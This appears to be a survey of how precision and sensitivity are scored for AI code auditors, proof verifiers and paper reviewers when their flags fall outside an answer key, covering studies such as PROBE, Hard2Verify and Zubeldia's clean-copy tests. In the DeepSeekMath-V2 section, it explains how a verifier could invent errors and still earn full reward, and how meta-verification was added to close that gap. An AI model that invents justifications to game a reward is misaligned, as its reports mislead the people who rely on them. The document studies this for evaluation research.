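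Precision was low partly because the search was thorough. When GPT-5.6 Luna audited each project in a single session, it reported 65 findings in total, and 32.3% of them matched the key. When it worked through the batches, it reported 2,774 findings and precision fell to 7.0%, but the number of matching findings rose from about 21 to about 194.

To find out whether the unmatched findings were real, the researchers drew 100 findings from each of nine models and gave them to a panel of AI judges. Two judges examined each finding, and two others took over if the first two disagreed. The judges had to try to demonstrate the bug on input a real user might supply. Excluding inconclusive cases, they confirmed 96% of the findings that matched the key and 84% of those that didn't.

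With 7% of findings matched and 84% of the rest confirmed, the formulas for the three rules give:

| Rule | Calculation | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Planted-only, applied to the listed bugs | 0.07 | 7% |
| Excluded | 0.07 / (1 − 0.84 × 0.93) | 32% |
| Credited | 0.07 + 0.84 × 0.93 | 85% |

One of the researchers also graded 180 findings without knowing which model had made them or what the panel had decided. The researcher and the panel agreed on 93% of cases (κ = 0.77), but this figure covers only the 131 findings on which both reached a verdict. In all nine disagreements, the panel confirmed the finding and the researcher rejected it. The researcher was unsure about another 43 findings, 35 of which the panel had confirmed. In total, the panel confirmed 147 of the 180 findings and the researcher confirmed 103.

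If the researcher's verdicts are right, then among the findings both judged, the panel accepted all 103 real ones and 9 of the 28 false ones (32%). Applying the formula for correcting a judge's errors lowers the share of unmatched findings that are real from 84% to about 76%, and credited precision from 85% to about 78%. This estimate is rough because it relies on one person's verdicts and the 28 findings that person rejected. The true credited precision is probably somewhat below 85%, but still more than ten times the planted-only figure.

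The models also differed much more in how often they were right than in how often they matched the key:

| Model | Precision against the key | Findings judged valid |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.1% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.6% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.0% | 89% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0% | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.9% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.4% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.8% | 64% |
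| Muse Spark 1.3 | 4.8% | 71% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash differ by only 0.3 points in precision against the key (middle column). But the panel rejected 27% of Gemini's findings and only 5% of Sol's, a difference too large to be due to sampling chance. A programmer choosing between the two models would care far more about the difference in rejection rates.

Some of the spread could come from the panel, since two of its four judges were OpenAI models and may have favoured OpenAI's models. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because DeepSeek's model did as well as OpenAI's, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did badly even though it was one of the two first-round judges.

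### Does "valid" mean "worth fixing"?

Even a perfect bug finder would score low on precision against PROBE's key. Paina and colleagues fitted curves to the pace of observed fixes to estimate how many of the January bugs maintainers would eventually fix. Their estimates ranged from about 5,200 within five years to 9,400 within ten. A finder that reported exactly those bugs would match only the 2,457 on the list, for a precision of 26% to 47%.

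These limits depend on projecting 18 months of data many years ahead. The researchers tried three curves that fit the observed period about equally well, but the resulting estimates of how many bugs maintainers would ever fix range from 13,000 to almost 750,000.

The agents' 7% is well below the lower limit, so the missing entries explain only part of the gap. The agents also found a different mix of bugs than the maintainers fixed. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' findings but 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. Code that failed to handle one supported form of input made up 7.7% of the findings and 18.0% of the fixes. The researchers estimate that 21% to 27% of the agents' findings would match the key if it also included every bug that maintainers would fix within ten years.

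The same findings are 7% precise if a flag counts as correct only when maintainers fixed the bug within 18 months, 21% to 27% precise if the limit is ten years, and about 85% precise if the bug only has to be real.

Paina and colleagues argue that the answer key reflects maintainers' priorities, because if maintainers had run out of time, the bugs they left would be the same types as those they fixed. But the types could also differ because people and agents discover bugs in different ways. People run the software, while these agents mostly read the code. About 11% of the bugs that maintainers fixed appeared only in a particular environment, such as one operating system, compared with 5% of the agents' findings. Another 4% required someone to look at the output or use the interface, compared with 0.7% for the agents.

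The panel's verdicts aren't enough to choose between these explanations, because the judges had to show that a bug occurs, not that it matters. A better test would be to send maintainers a random sample of the valid findings and record which ones they fix. Until someone does that, the 85% figure estimates how often the agents are right but provides little evidence of how often a busy maintainer would want their reports.

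The key itself contains errors. When the researchers checked 100 of its entries by hand, they rejected 12. An AI agent rejected 17 of the same 100, but the two lists shared only six entries, so the researchers kept the whole set. If 12% of the entries are wrong and no agent matched any of them, the best recall would rise from 20.8% to about 24%.

### A competition with planted and unplanted vulnerabilities

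In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems found 54 of 70 planted vulnerabilities and 18 real ones that nobody had planted. Counting only the planted ones would leave out 18 of the 72 vulnerabilities found.

Sensitivity to the planted vulnerabilities is 77%. Adding the 18 others to both the catches and the total raises it to 82%, although that total still omits any real vulnerability that every team missed. Calculating precision would also require the number of false reports. But even if the teams had made none, planted-only scoring would count 18 of their 72 different discoveries as false alarms, for a precision of 75%.

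That loss is far smaller than in PROBE, where more than 90% of the valid findings were outside the answer key. Planted-only scoring loses the least when the planted flaws make up most of what a reviewer can find, but PROBE's agents were searching whole projects for bugs of any kind.

The table compares the rules and results. A dash means that no figure is available.

| Study | Treatment of unmatched flags | Reported precision | Precision after verification |
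|---|---|---|---|
| Song, October 2026 | False alarms | 21.0% to 35.1% | — |
| Song, March 2026 | False alarms; repeats also count against the reviewer | 29.7% with one round, 20.4% with two | — |
| Lu and colleagues | False alarms | 24.6% when the system found nine faults | — |
| Luo and colleagues | Not scored | — | — |
| Li and colleagues | Separate test on repaired code | — | — |
| Paina and colleagues | Outside the main score, with a sample verified separately | 4.8% to 8.1% | About 85% overall, 64% to 95% by model |
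| AI Cyber Challenge | Real vulnerabilities counted separately | — | — |

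## How much does it change results for mathematical proofs?

In PROBE, verifying the unlisted bugs raised precision from about 7% to about 85%. Results for mathematical proofs tend to change less, because many proof studies score one verdict per proof instead of a list of flags. In one study, the share of correct proofs that GPT-5-mini accepted rose from 85% to about 92% after a correction for errors that the human graders missed. The correction is large for strong models and almost zero for a weak one, so the usual scoring understates the difference between strong and weak models.

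Researchers in this field call an AI critic that checks proofs a *verifier*. In this section, the verifier is the reviewer being tested, not the judge who checks its flags. Most proof benchmarks use natural errors annotated by mathematicians instead of planted ones, so the counterpart of an unplanted flaw is an *unlisted* flaw, a real error that the annotators missed.

### One error can sink a proof

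Unlisted flaws affect scores more for proofs than for code. A program with a bug may still give the right result for most inputs, but a proof with one serious error does not establish its theorem, however good the other steps are, and later steps that rely on the error fail too. A code reviewer who reports an unlisted flaw adds one false alarm to a list of perhaps 20 comments, whereas a verifier that reports one rejects the proof, and its whole answer counts as wrong if the answer key calls that proof correct.

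Unlisted flaws in proofs can also be harder to confirm than a crash, which is easy to reproduce. A theorem can be true even though a step in its proof doesn't follow, so there may be no wrong result to point to.

### First errors, single steps and whole proofs

Suppose a proof has ten steps. Step 4 contains an error, and steps 5 to 10 all rely on it. Step 2 contains a separate flaw that the annotators missed. A *step-level* key marks every step as right or wrong, a *first-error* key records only step 4, and a *whole-proof* key records only that the proof is invalid. If the step-level key also marks the dependent steps as wrong, the scores are:

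| Steps flagged | Step-level key | First-error key | Whole-proof key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 of 7 caught | Right | Right |
| 5 to 10 | 6 of 7 caught | Wrong | Right |
| 2 and 4 | 1 of 7 caught, 1 false alarm | Wrong | Right |
| None | 0 of 7 caught | Wrong | Wrong |

The verifier that flagged steps 2 and 4 found both original errors, but under two of the three keys it scores lower than the verifier that flagged only step 4. The whole-proof key does not lower its score, because the proof is invalid either way. Under that key, flagging an unlisted flaw lowers a verifier's score only when the annotators found no error in the proof.

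In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) scored the same proofs in all three ways. They collected 200 AI-written solutions to recent competition problems, and mathematicians marked 780 of the 1,860 steps as wrong, including any step derived from an earlier mistake. The researchers then tested 29 verifiers. Their main measure, *balanced F1*, is the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy on correct items and its accuracy on flawed ones.

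| Verifier | Whole proof | Single steps | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83.7 | 74.6 | 60.6 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked second at judging whole proofs and single steps but sixth at finding the first error. Much of the drop is probably because identifying the exact step is harder than rejecting the proof. The scoring may also contribute, because a verifier that identifies a real, earlier flaw gets the same score as one that flags a sound step.

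ProcessBench, an older benchmark, has an answer key that lists only the first error in a solution. According to *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025), a verifier must name the earliest wrong step in each of 3,400 solutions or declare all steps correct. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) distinguishes two ways a verifier can fail on a flawed solution, which are accepting it and naming a step other than the one in the key. The distinction is useful here because only a verifier that named a step can have found a flaw the key doesn't list.

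Whole-proof keys have a different weakness, which Recchia and colleagues describe in *FindTheFlaws*. They argue that a correct rejection doesn't show that the judge found the real problem, and that a method that rejects flawed solutions for the wrong reasons may fail on new ones. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) wrote a rule that judged proofs without checking their reasoning. It called a proof incorrect if the problem contained the word "triangle", correct if the proof contained a line of three dashes, and incorrect otherwise. The rule gave the right verdict on 65% of the test proofs in the Open Proof Corpus, a large set of human-graded AI proofs, and beat GPT-4.1. It worked because AI models often fail at geometry and the OpenAI models that wrote many of the correct proofs used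 dashes to separate sections.

### Fatal and recoverable errors

Not every error invalidates a proof. Suppose a student solves x² = 3x by dividing both sides by x, which gives x = 3 and misses the solution x = 0. If the problem asks for all solutions, the error invalidates the proof. If it says that x is positive, the division is allowed and the student just didn't say why.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes this distinction in its answer key. Mathematicians with PhD-level training annotated 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. For each proof, they recorded the first *fatal* error, meaning one that breaks the whole argument, and any earlier *recoverable* errors, which need only a small correction or an extra justification.

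The researchers rejected first-error keys because AI-written proofs often contain a small slip before the error that matters. In one of their examples, a model tries to prove that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all curves enclosing a given area. Step 5 contains an easily fixed sign convention error, but the proof fails because step 9 assumes without proof that a shortest curve exists. A first-error key would list step 5, so a verifier that named only step 9 would be scored as wrong.

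An AI judge compares a verifier's report with the experts' annotations and awards 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0 points. For steps before the first fatal error, the rule resembles planted-only scoring. A flag is a false positive if the experts did not mark that step or gave a different reason, and any significant false positive rules out full marks. A verifier that finds the fatal error and an earlier flaw that the experts missed can therefore drop to 0.75. For steps after the fatal error, the rule is closer to excluded scoring. The judge does not count a flag as false merely because it is missing from the experts' annotations, but may do so if the proof's text doesn't support the claim.

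The distinction doesn't remove the problem of nitpicks. Under the instructions, a proof is correct only if it has neither kind of error, so a verifier gets 0 points if it finds nothing wrong with a proof that has one notation slip. Among studies that use competition proofs marked out of 7, Mahdavi and colleagues count a 6 as correct, while a study of pessimistic verification, discussed below, requires all 7 points. The same objection to a one-point slip could therefore be a false alarm in the first study and a hit in the second.

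Requiring models to reject a proof for the right reason lowers their scores considerably. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but its score on them fell to 55.1% when Kong and colleagues also judged its reasons. The average drop across the 11 models they tested was 12.3 points. A report also loses points for omitting a recoverable error or adding an unlisted one, so these drops don't show how often a model rejected a proof for a bad reason.

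### When the verifier is right and the grader is wrong

In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined verifiers' objections to proofs that human graders considered correct. In *pessimistic verification*, a model checks a proof several times and rejects it if any check finds an error. The best version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, making at most seven checks in the setting they used most.

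The method makes both real discoveries and false alarms more likely. If each check rejects 2% of correct proofs, and the checks are independent, seven checks together will reject about 13% of correct proofs (1 − 0.98⁷).

The researchers tested pessimistic verification on IMO-GradingBench, which contains 1,000 human-graded solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. With a single check, GPT-5-mini accepted 91.7% of the proofs labelled correct and, judging by its balanced F1 score, rejected about 66% of the flawed ones. With pessimistic verification, it rejected 81.6% of the flawed proofs but accepted only 85.0% of those labelled correct. Stricter checking seems to have nearly doubled the share of correct proofs that the model wrongly rejected, from 8.3% to 15.0%.

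The researchers then re-read a sample of those rejected proofs and sorted the verifiers' objections into three groups. A critical objection identifies an error or a hard-to-fill gap that affects the whole proof. A minor objection concerns a typo or another easily fixed problem, and a nonsense objection rests on a misunderstanding.

| Verifier | Critical | Minor | Nonsense | Share critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
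| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 45% |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 | 50% |
| Qwen3-30B | 1 | 1 | 18 | 5% |

Half of GPT-5-mini's sampled rejections were therefore justified, according to the researchers. If the same is true of all its rejections, half of the 15% of proofs it rejected were never correct and should not be in that group. Out of every 100 proofs labelled correct, 92.5 really are, and GPT-5-mini accepted 85 of them:

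correct proofs accepted = 85 / (85 + 7.5) ≈ 92%

This calculation assumes that the 20 sampled objections are typical and that every accepted proof is correct. With 10 critical objections in a sample of only 20, the true share of critical objections could plausibly be between 30% and 70%, which gives an acceptance rate between 89% and 95%. If some accepted proofs contain errors that both the grader and GPT-5-mini missed, the rate is slightly lower.

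The prompt told the verifiers to accept proofs whose only problems were minor and easy to fix, so rejections based on minor objections were mistakes by the study's own standard. Counting those objections as justified would raise the figure to about 97%.

Even after the correction, pessimistic verification may still reject more correct proofs than the single check does. The single check accepted 91.7% of the proofs labelled correct, but that figure needs correcting too, because 7.5 in every 100 of those proofs were wrongly labelled. If the single check accepted all the wrongly labelled proofs, its corrected acceptance rate is (91.7 − 7.5) / 92.5, or 91%, and the stricter method's rate is no lower. If it rejected all of them, its corrected rate is 91.7 / 92.5, or 99%, and the stricter method's rate is about seven points lower. The published counts aren't enough to tell which is closer to the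 truth.

### Why strong verifiers lose the most

If the answer key is always taken as right, the four verifiers' rejections count equally, although 80% of Gemini's sampled objections were critical and only 5% of Qwen's were. Suppose all four had accepted 85% of the proofs labelled correct, as GPT-5-mini did. Applying the same correction to each gives:

| Verifier | Apparent acceptance | Corrected acceptance |
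|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 85% | 97% |
| GPT-5-mini | 85% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 91% |
| Qwen3-30B | 85% | 86% |

Verifiers with identical scores would differ by about 11 points if they were credited for finding real errors that graders had overlooked. The samples are too small to separate GPT-5 from GPT-5-mini, but there is little doubt that Qwen's objections were worse than the others'. A strong verifier loses more because it finds more of these overlooked errors, and the scoring counts each one as a mistake. PROBE found a similar pattern in code, where models with nearly equal precision against the key differed widely in how many of their findings were valid.

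These counts call for some caution because Huang and colleagues judged objections produced by their own method and report no independent or blind rating. They do publish the cases they examined, so others can check them. They say that most objections from GPT-5-mini and stronger models identified critical errors, which is true of the three models combined (27 of 50) but not of GPT-5 alone (9 of 20).

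Researchers who review their own system do not always favour it. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), the researchers inspected 17 cases in which their verifier and GPT-5.4 had disagreed about a solution, and found GPT-5.4 right in 13 and their own verifier right in 4. Part of the difficulty was deciding how complete a proof must be. In two cases, their verifier had rejected arguments that reused the same pattern of reasoning because the analogy was not spelled out.

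Kong and colleagues' results suggest the opposite of Huang and colleagues'. In *AdvancedMathBench*, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 proofs that the experts considered valid, and the researchers classified 94 of those rejections as too strict. The model often objected to conventional omissions, equivalent wordings or harmless choices of notation. On this evidence, almost all of a strong verifier's disputed rejections are nitpicks or mistakes, and correcting for unlisted flaws would barely change its score.

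The two studies' results may differ because people made the answer keys in different ways. Kong and colleagues' annotators could see several AI-generated reviews of each proof and were warned not to trust them, so they had probably already considered many of the errors that a strong model would find. The prompts also differed, and Kong and colleagues told verifiers to judge conservatively when a step lacked justification, which encourages strictness. Their categories for wrong rejections were excessive strictness, a mismatch of interpretation and "other", so an error that the experts had missed had no category of its own.

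The size of the correction depends on how thoroughly people checked the proofs labelled correct. It raises a strong verifier's score a lot if graders worked alone and missed real errors, but perhaps very little if they had already reviewed AI-generated objections.

### How many labels are wrong?

Errors in the answer key limit what a benchmark can measure, even if researchers never look at individual flags. Mahdavi and colleagues cite an estimate that human labels in the Open Proof Corpus are 90.4% accurate. The AI model gpt-oss-120B agreed with the labels on 87.67% of the test proofs. A perfect verifier would agree on only about 90.4%, less than three points more.

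The model's measured accuracy was 87.67%, but its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 78% (87.67 − 9.6), if it agreed with every wrong label, to about 97% (87.67 + 9.6), if it disagreed with every wrong label. Mahdavi and colleagues concluded that the test set is unsuitable for evaluating strong verifiers, and they used the corpus only to train a weaker one.

Using a strong model to write the labels doesn't avoid the problem. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5 label AI-written proofs for another of their benchmarks, citing their case study as support for that choice. But in the same case study, 11 of GPT-5's 20 sampled rejections were based on minor or nonsensical objections. A benchmark with GPT-5's labels would treat proofs rejected on such grounds as invalid and penalise any verifier that accepted them.

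Errors also turn up in worked solutions by human experts. For one part of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues began with 187 solutions from TheoremQA, a collection of university-level problems in mathematics, science and finance. They used GPT-4 to plant an error in each solution, reviewed every result by hand, and kept only 95. Some of the others had mistakes in the original data, while some were too brief to verify or had no reasonable planted error. Four of the 95 altered solutions still reached the right answer by coincidence, so checking the answer alone would have missed the flaw.

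Recchia and colleagues asked specialists to write deceptive explanations for science questions, each with a clear first error that other experts would locate at the same step. This makes the first-error key more reliable and less open to dispute, but it also makes the material less like ordinary work, where the first error is often debatable.

Another part of their dataset has a label for such disputes. Two or three specialists reviewed each sentence of AI-written arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The researchers labelled a sentence ambiguous if only one specialist objected to it. This applied to 890 of 4,843 sentences, or 18%. A flag on one of those sentences is neither a clear hit nor a clear false alarm. In *Hard2Verify*, by contrast, annotators had to mark every step as correct or incorrect.

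### When every flag outside the key is a "false error"

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tests verifiers that return a list of errors, which makes its results easier to compare with those for code. In the paper's method, a model rewrites a proof as small modules, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument, and checks each module separately. A later step keeps only the objections serious enough to report.

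They define a "false error" as any flag that matches no annotated error. One of their benchmarks consists of 100 mathematics papers whose authors later posted a correction with a note such as "Lemma 4.1 has been corrected". These notes disclose 109 errors, but the papers may contain others that their authors missed or fixed without saying so. The researchers therefore describe their count of false errors as an upper bound on false alarms, and their precision as a lower bound.

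Even after eight runs, the verifiers missed roughly 40% of the disclosed errors and raised several unmatched flags per paper. Suppose a verifier finds 60% of the disclosed errors, or about 0.65 per paper, and raises three other flags per paper. Its reported precision is 0.65 / 3.65, or 18%. If one of those three is right, its true precision is 1.65 / 3.65, or 45%.

Matching creates an error in the opposite direction. An AI judge compares only the flag's location with the planted error's, so a flag that names the right lemma but gives the wrong reason still counts as a hit.

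The researchers built a second benchmark to address both problems. It contains 16 AI-written proofs of research-level statements, with 24 errors that expert referees had described in detail. The researchers kept a proof only if the referees agreed that it needed major revisions or agreed that it was essentially flawless. A reported error counts as a match only if it gives both the right location and the right reason. In a single run, the researchers' method found 66% of the errors with 77% precision, while direct checking by the same model found 54% with 76% precision.

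Barkallah and colleagues treat 77% as a direct measurement because they consider the referees' list complete. But two or three referees can all miss the same error, so this figure may also be somewhat too low. It is still likely to be much closer to the truth than precision on the 100 papers, where the key contains only what authors chose to disclose. The number of flags that need checking also varies greatly with the material. In *Learning Strategies To Break Judges*, Shabadi, Naik and colleagues (2026) counted flags by GPT-5.6 Sol that fell outside their answer key and that nobody had validated. The average per review was 1.62 for Olympiad solutions, 16.88 for graduate course notes, 6.05 for research papers and 0.21 for manuscripts published by OpenAI.

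### Rewarding a verifier for issues that exist

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, first trained a verifier on proofs that experts had scored. The verifier listed the issues in each proof and gave it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. If its report followed the required format, its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's.

This reward did not depend on whether the reported issues were real. If an expert had given a proof a score of 0, the verifier could invent an error, also score the proof 0, and receive the full reward. Training could therefore produce accurate scores with unreliable explanations, which would be little help to anyone trying to fix the proof.

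To address this, the researchers used *meta-verification*, in which a second model checks whether the issues the verifier reports exist and whether they justify its score. They trained this model on experts' ratings of the quality of the verifier's reports. The new reward multiplies the old one by the second model's quality rating. The table assumes a rating of 1 for a real issue and 0 for an invented one.

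| Expert's score | Verifier's score | Issue named | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Real | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Invented | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Real, but the expert missed it | 0 | 0 |

After this change, the average quality rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the second model produced those ratings, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from that model. Some of the gain may therefore reflect the second model's rating habits rather than better reports. New expert ratings would have been stronger evidence.

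In a more independent test, Kong and colleagues trained one verifier with a reward for the right verdict and another with a reward that also depended on its reasons. They then compared only the verdicts with experts' labels, on 94 proofs that neither verifier had trained on. The verifier rewarded for its reasons rejected 72.1% of the invalid proofs, compared with 67.3% for the other, and accepted about the same share of valid ones. The gain is modest and the test is small, but its scoring doesn't depend on the judge that supplied the reward.

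Both teams use the term meta-verification, but they score unlisted flaws differently. Kong and colleagues' judge compares each report with the experts' annotations, so reporting a real flaw that the experts didn't annotate can lower the reward. Shao and colleagues' second model checks whether the reported issue exists, which is closer to credited scoring. Its task is harder because judges are generally less reliable without a known flaw to look for.

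Rahman and colleagues tried a version that takes fewer resources, *meta-critique*, in which the same model reviews its own first report for missed mistakes and wrongly flagged steps. They used the revised reports to train other verifiers. Adding this review to a majority vote over several independent attempts added little. It raised one type of verifier's score on ProcessBench from 66.6 to 66.9 but lowered another's from 65.0 to 63.7.

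The new reward doesn't fix the case in the last row of the DeepSeek table, where an expert gave a flawed proof full marks. A verifier that finds the flaw and scores the proof 0 still gets no reward, because its score reward is zero and is multiplied by the quality rating.

Shao and colleagues later began labelling proofs automatically. The verifier reviewed each new proof many times, and a vote among further checks decided whether each reported issue was real. If enough of the reports giving the proof its lowest score were confirmed, that score became its label. Proofs with no confirmed issues got full marks, and unclear cases were discarded or sent to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely. The verifier could now get credit for finding a flaw that a human grader would have missed, as long as enough of the reports found it. The researchers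 say the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but they give no figure.

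## What do reviewers flag in research papers before any error is planted?

Reviewers raise flags on research papers even when nobody has planted an error. Zubeldia and colleagues had those flags judged one by one, and for most of the AI systems they tested, fewer than 10% were false.

### What a clean copy can measure

In a clean-copy control, the same reviewer separately reads two copies of a paper, one with planted errors and one without. Flags on the clean copy can't match a planted error, but some may still be correct.

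Suppose a reviewer reads both versions of a paper, and the altered version has four planted errors. Experts then check every flag:

| Kind of flag | Clean copy | Altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| Planted error | 0 | 3 |
| Real unplanted flaw | 7 | 6 |
| False claim | 3 | 3 |
| All flags | 10 | 12 |

Counting all ten clean-copy flags as false alarms would overstate the false claims by seven.

Subtracting the clean copy's total from the planted copy's gives 2. Averaged over many papers, this difference estimates how many flags the planted errors add on balance. Here the reviewer caught 3 planted errors but reported one fewer unplanted flaw, so the difference is smaller than the number caught. The difference also doesn't measure false alarms, because it would be the same whether the flags on the clean copy were all correct or all invented.

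A more careful method is to compare the flags one by one and remove those that appear on both copies. Suppose seven flags appear on both, five describing real flaws and two making false claims. That leaves five flags on the altered copy: the three planted errors, one real unplanted flaw and one false claim. Precision is then 3/5, or 60%. Excluded scoring would give 3/6, or 50%, because it removes only the real unplanted flaws and keeps all three false claims in the count. Subtraction also removes repeated false claims, so a reviewer that makes the same false claim every time it reads a paper would never lose points for it.

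Researchers can also use clean copies to test the matcher by comparing the flags raised on them with the answer key. Clean copies don't contain the planted errors, so any match means that either the matcher is too loose or the original paper already had a similar flaw.

### Twelve AI reviewers on 30 preprints

Zubeldia and colleagues made four copies of each of their 30 preprints, one clean and three with planted errors. Each altered copy normally had four errors: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one general error, such as a contradiction between the abstract and the body. Each type of error was subtle in one copy, clear in another and blatant in the third. One preprint had too few equations to receive any mathematical errors.

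The researchers tested twelve systems. Six were single calls to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, with either a one-sentence prompt or almost 6,000 words of instructions. Two used Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs and fetch papers, with similar short and long prompts. Three were publicly available reviewers, one of which the researchers ran only on the astrophysics papers. The last was Skepthical, the researchers' own system, which looks up cited papers, checks equations with computer algebra and recalculates numbers with code.

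An AI model first picked out the clear flags in the clean-copy reviews, leaving aside tentative points and matters of interpretation. AI panels then judged the citation flags with the cited papers attached, and the general flags with the preprint attached. Python code checked the numerical flags, and Skepthical's mathematics module checked the mathematical ones. These checks classed each flag as confirmed, false or ambiguous.

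The table shows some of the results. The false-positive rate is the share of flags on clean copies that were judged false. The 471-word medium prompt was an additional test outside the main twelve systems.

| System | Planted errors caught, astrophysics | False-positive rate, astrophysics | Planted errors caught, machine learning | False-positive rate, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 2.8% | 76.7% | 4.0% |
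| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 60.5% | 8.7% | 63.9% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5, medium prompt | 68.9% | 17.1% | 76.1% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3% | 3.4% | 81.1% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 36.7% | 1.0% | 43.9% | 5.9% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 61.0% | 3.5% | 73.3% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 37.3% | 5.6% | 51.1% | 22.7% |

Two small models that other researchers had trained on review data had the highest false-positive rates and caught almost none of the planted errors. All the other systems had rates below 9% on astrophysics papers. On machine learning papers, six of the other nine were below 10%, and the three single models with the long prompt ranged from 11.5% to 22.7%.

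Skepthical raised 106 flags on the clean astrophysics papers, three of which were false, and 99 on the machine learning papers, four of which were false. If every flag on a clean copy counted as false, its false-flag rate would be 100%, the same as for a system that invented all its flags.

Mathematical flags were the least reliable. Across the systems built on leading models, 30% of mathematical flags were false on astrophysics papers and 67% on machine learning papers, compared with 3% of general flags. Mathematical flags accounted for half of all false positives in both fields.

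A reviewer can therefore lower its false-positive rate by making more general comments. On machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 made 12 false claims among 131 flags (9.2%) with the short prompt and 9 among 69 (13.0%) with the long one. The rate rose despite fewer false claims because the model also made far fewer correct or ambiguous comments.

The medium prompt shows why it is useful to test clean copies too. On astrophysics, it gave GPT-5.5 its best detection rate, so it would have looked like the best choice in a study that counted only planted errors. But it also raised the false-positive rate to 17.1%, five times the rate with the long prompt, and most of the excess came from mathematical flags.

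### How reliable are the low false-positive rates?

Ambiguous flags count in the total but not as false, so a false-positive rate of 2.8% does not mean that 97.2% of the flags were right. Suppose judges confirm 70 of 100 flags, reject 4 and call 26 ambiguous. The false-positive rate is 4%, but up to 30% of the flags could be false. The rates also cover only the flags that the first AI model considered clear, so they may not apply to every flag in a review.

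Using Skepthical's own module to check mathematical flags could favour Skepthical, since a module is unlikely to reject a claim it produced. The effect may be small, because most of the planted mathematical errors that Skepthical caught came from its general reading of the paper. On astrophysics, its mathematics section identified only 7 of the 31. A module that misses so many errors may also reject some correct flags, although finding an error is a different task from checking a claim about one. Both possibilities make the 30% and 67% figures for mathematics less certain.

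One of the researchers checked 132 of the AI panel's decisions about whether a review had caught a planted error, all for a single astrophysics paper, and agreed with 127. In the other five, the panel had credited a catch that the researcher rejected. Nobody similarly checked the verdicts on clean-copy flags, where the AI judges agreed with each other much less.

A confirmed flag may also be a nitpick, because the judges had to decide only whether the issue was real.

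### Do weaker papers get more flags?

If flags on unaltered papers were mostly noise, stronger and weaker papers should receive about the same number. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* by comparing stronger and weaker papers submitted to two machine learning conferences in 2021 and 2022. They judged strength by citations, awards, reviewers' scores or a combination of these.

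The study's best reviewer was GPT-5.5 running in OpenAIReview, an open-source system from the Chicago Human+AI Lab that reads a paper passage by passage while keeping a summary of what came before. It averaged 22.2 comments on weaker papers and 15.8 on stronger ones. The weaker paper received more comments in 83% of pairs (counting ties as half), versus 50% expected by chance.

This suggests that many of the comments respond to something real, though not that any particular comment is right. A badly written paper might attract more mistaken objections as well as more valid ones. The models may also have recognised some of the famous papers from their training data. The difference of 6.4 comments doesn't measure the number of real flaws, because the stronger papers probably have flaws too, just as a clean copy does when its comments are subtracted.

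Nguyen and colleagues also compared three AI systems' comments on 70 papers with those of the conferences' human reviewers. The AI systems together flagged about 22 paragraphs per paper, and human reviewers had commented on about 7 of those. Two comments on the same paragraph may make different points, so agreement on actual flaws is probably lower.

The human reviewers wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about novelty and the paper as a whole, while the AI systems wrote most of the comments on technical details. A study that used human reviews as its answer key would therefore count many correct technical flags as false alarms.

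### When real flaws crowd out planted ones

A limit on the number of flags can lower sensitivity to planted errors. If a reviewer may list only five flaws and the paper already has five more serious ones, a good reviewer will leave the planted error out. This counts as a miss even if the reviewer noticed the error. The scoring rules for unmatched flags don't affect sensitivity, so crediting the five unplanted flaws would raise precision but wouldn't correct the miss.

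The loss can be large. Suppose a reviewer notices 80% of planted errors and has 20 possible flags for each paper, but may submit only 10. If it picks at random, each planted error it notices has a 50% chance of being submitted, and measured sensitivity falls to 40%. Sensitivity would fall further if the reviewer ranked more serious, unplanted flaws first.

In *FLAWS*, Xi and colleagues asked models to list up to ten suspect passages per paper, most important first. Each paper had one planted error, meant to undermine a central claim. The table shows how often each model's first one, three, six or ten passages included it:

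| Model | First 1 | First 3 | First 6 | First 10 | Median number listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 30.0% | 39.1% | 9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 28.3% | 35.2% | 9 |
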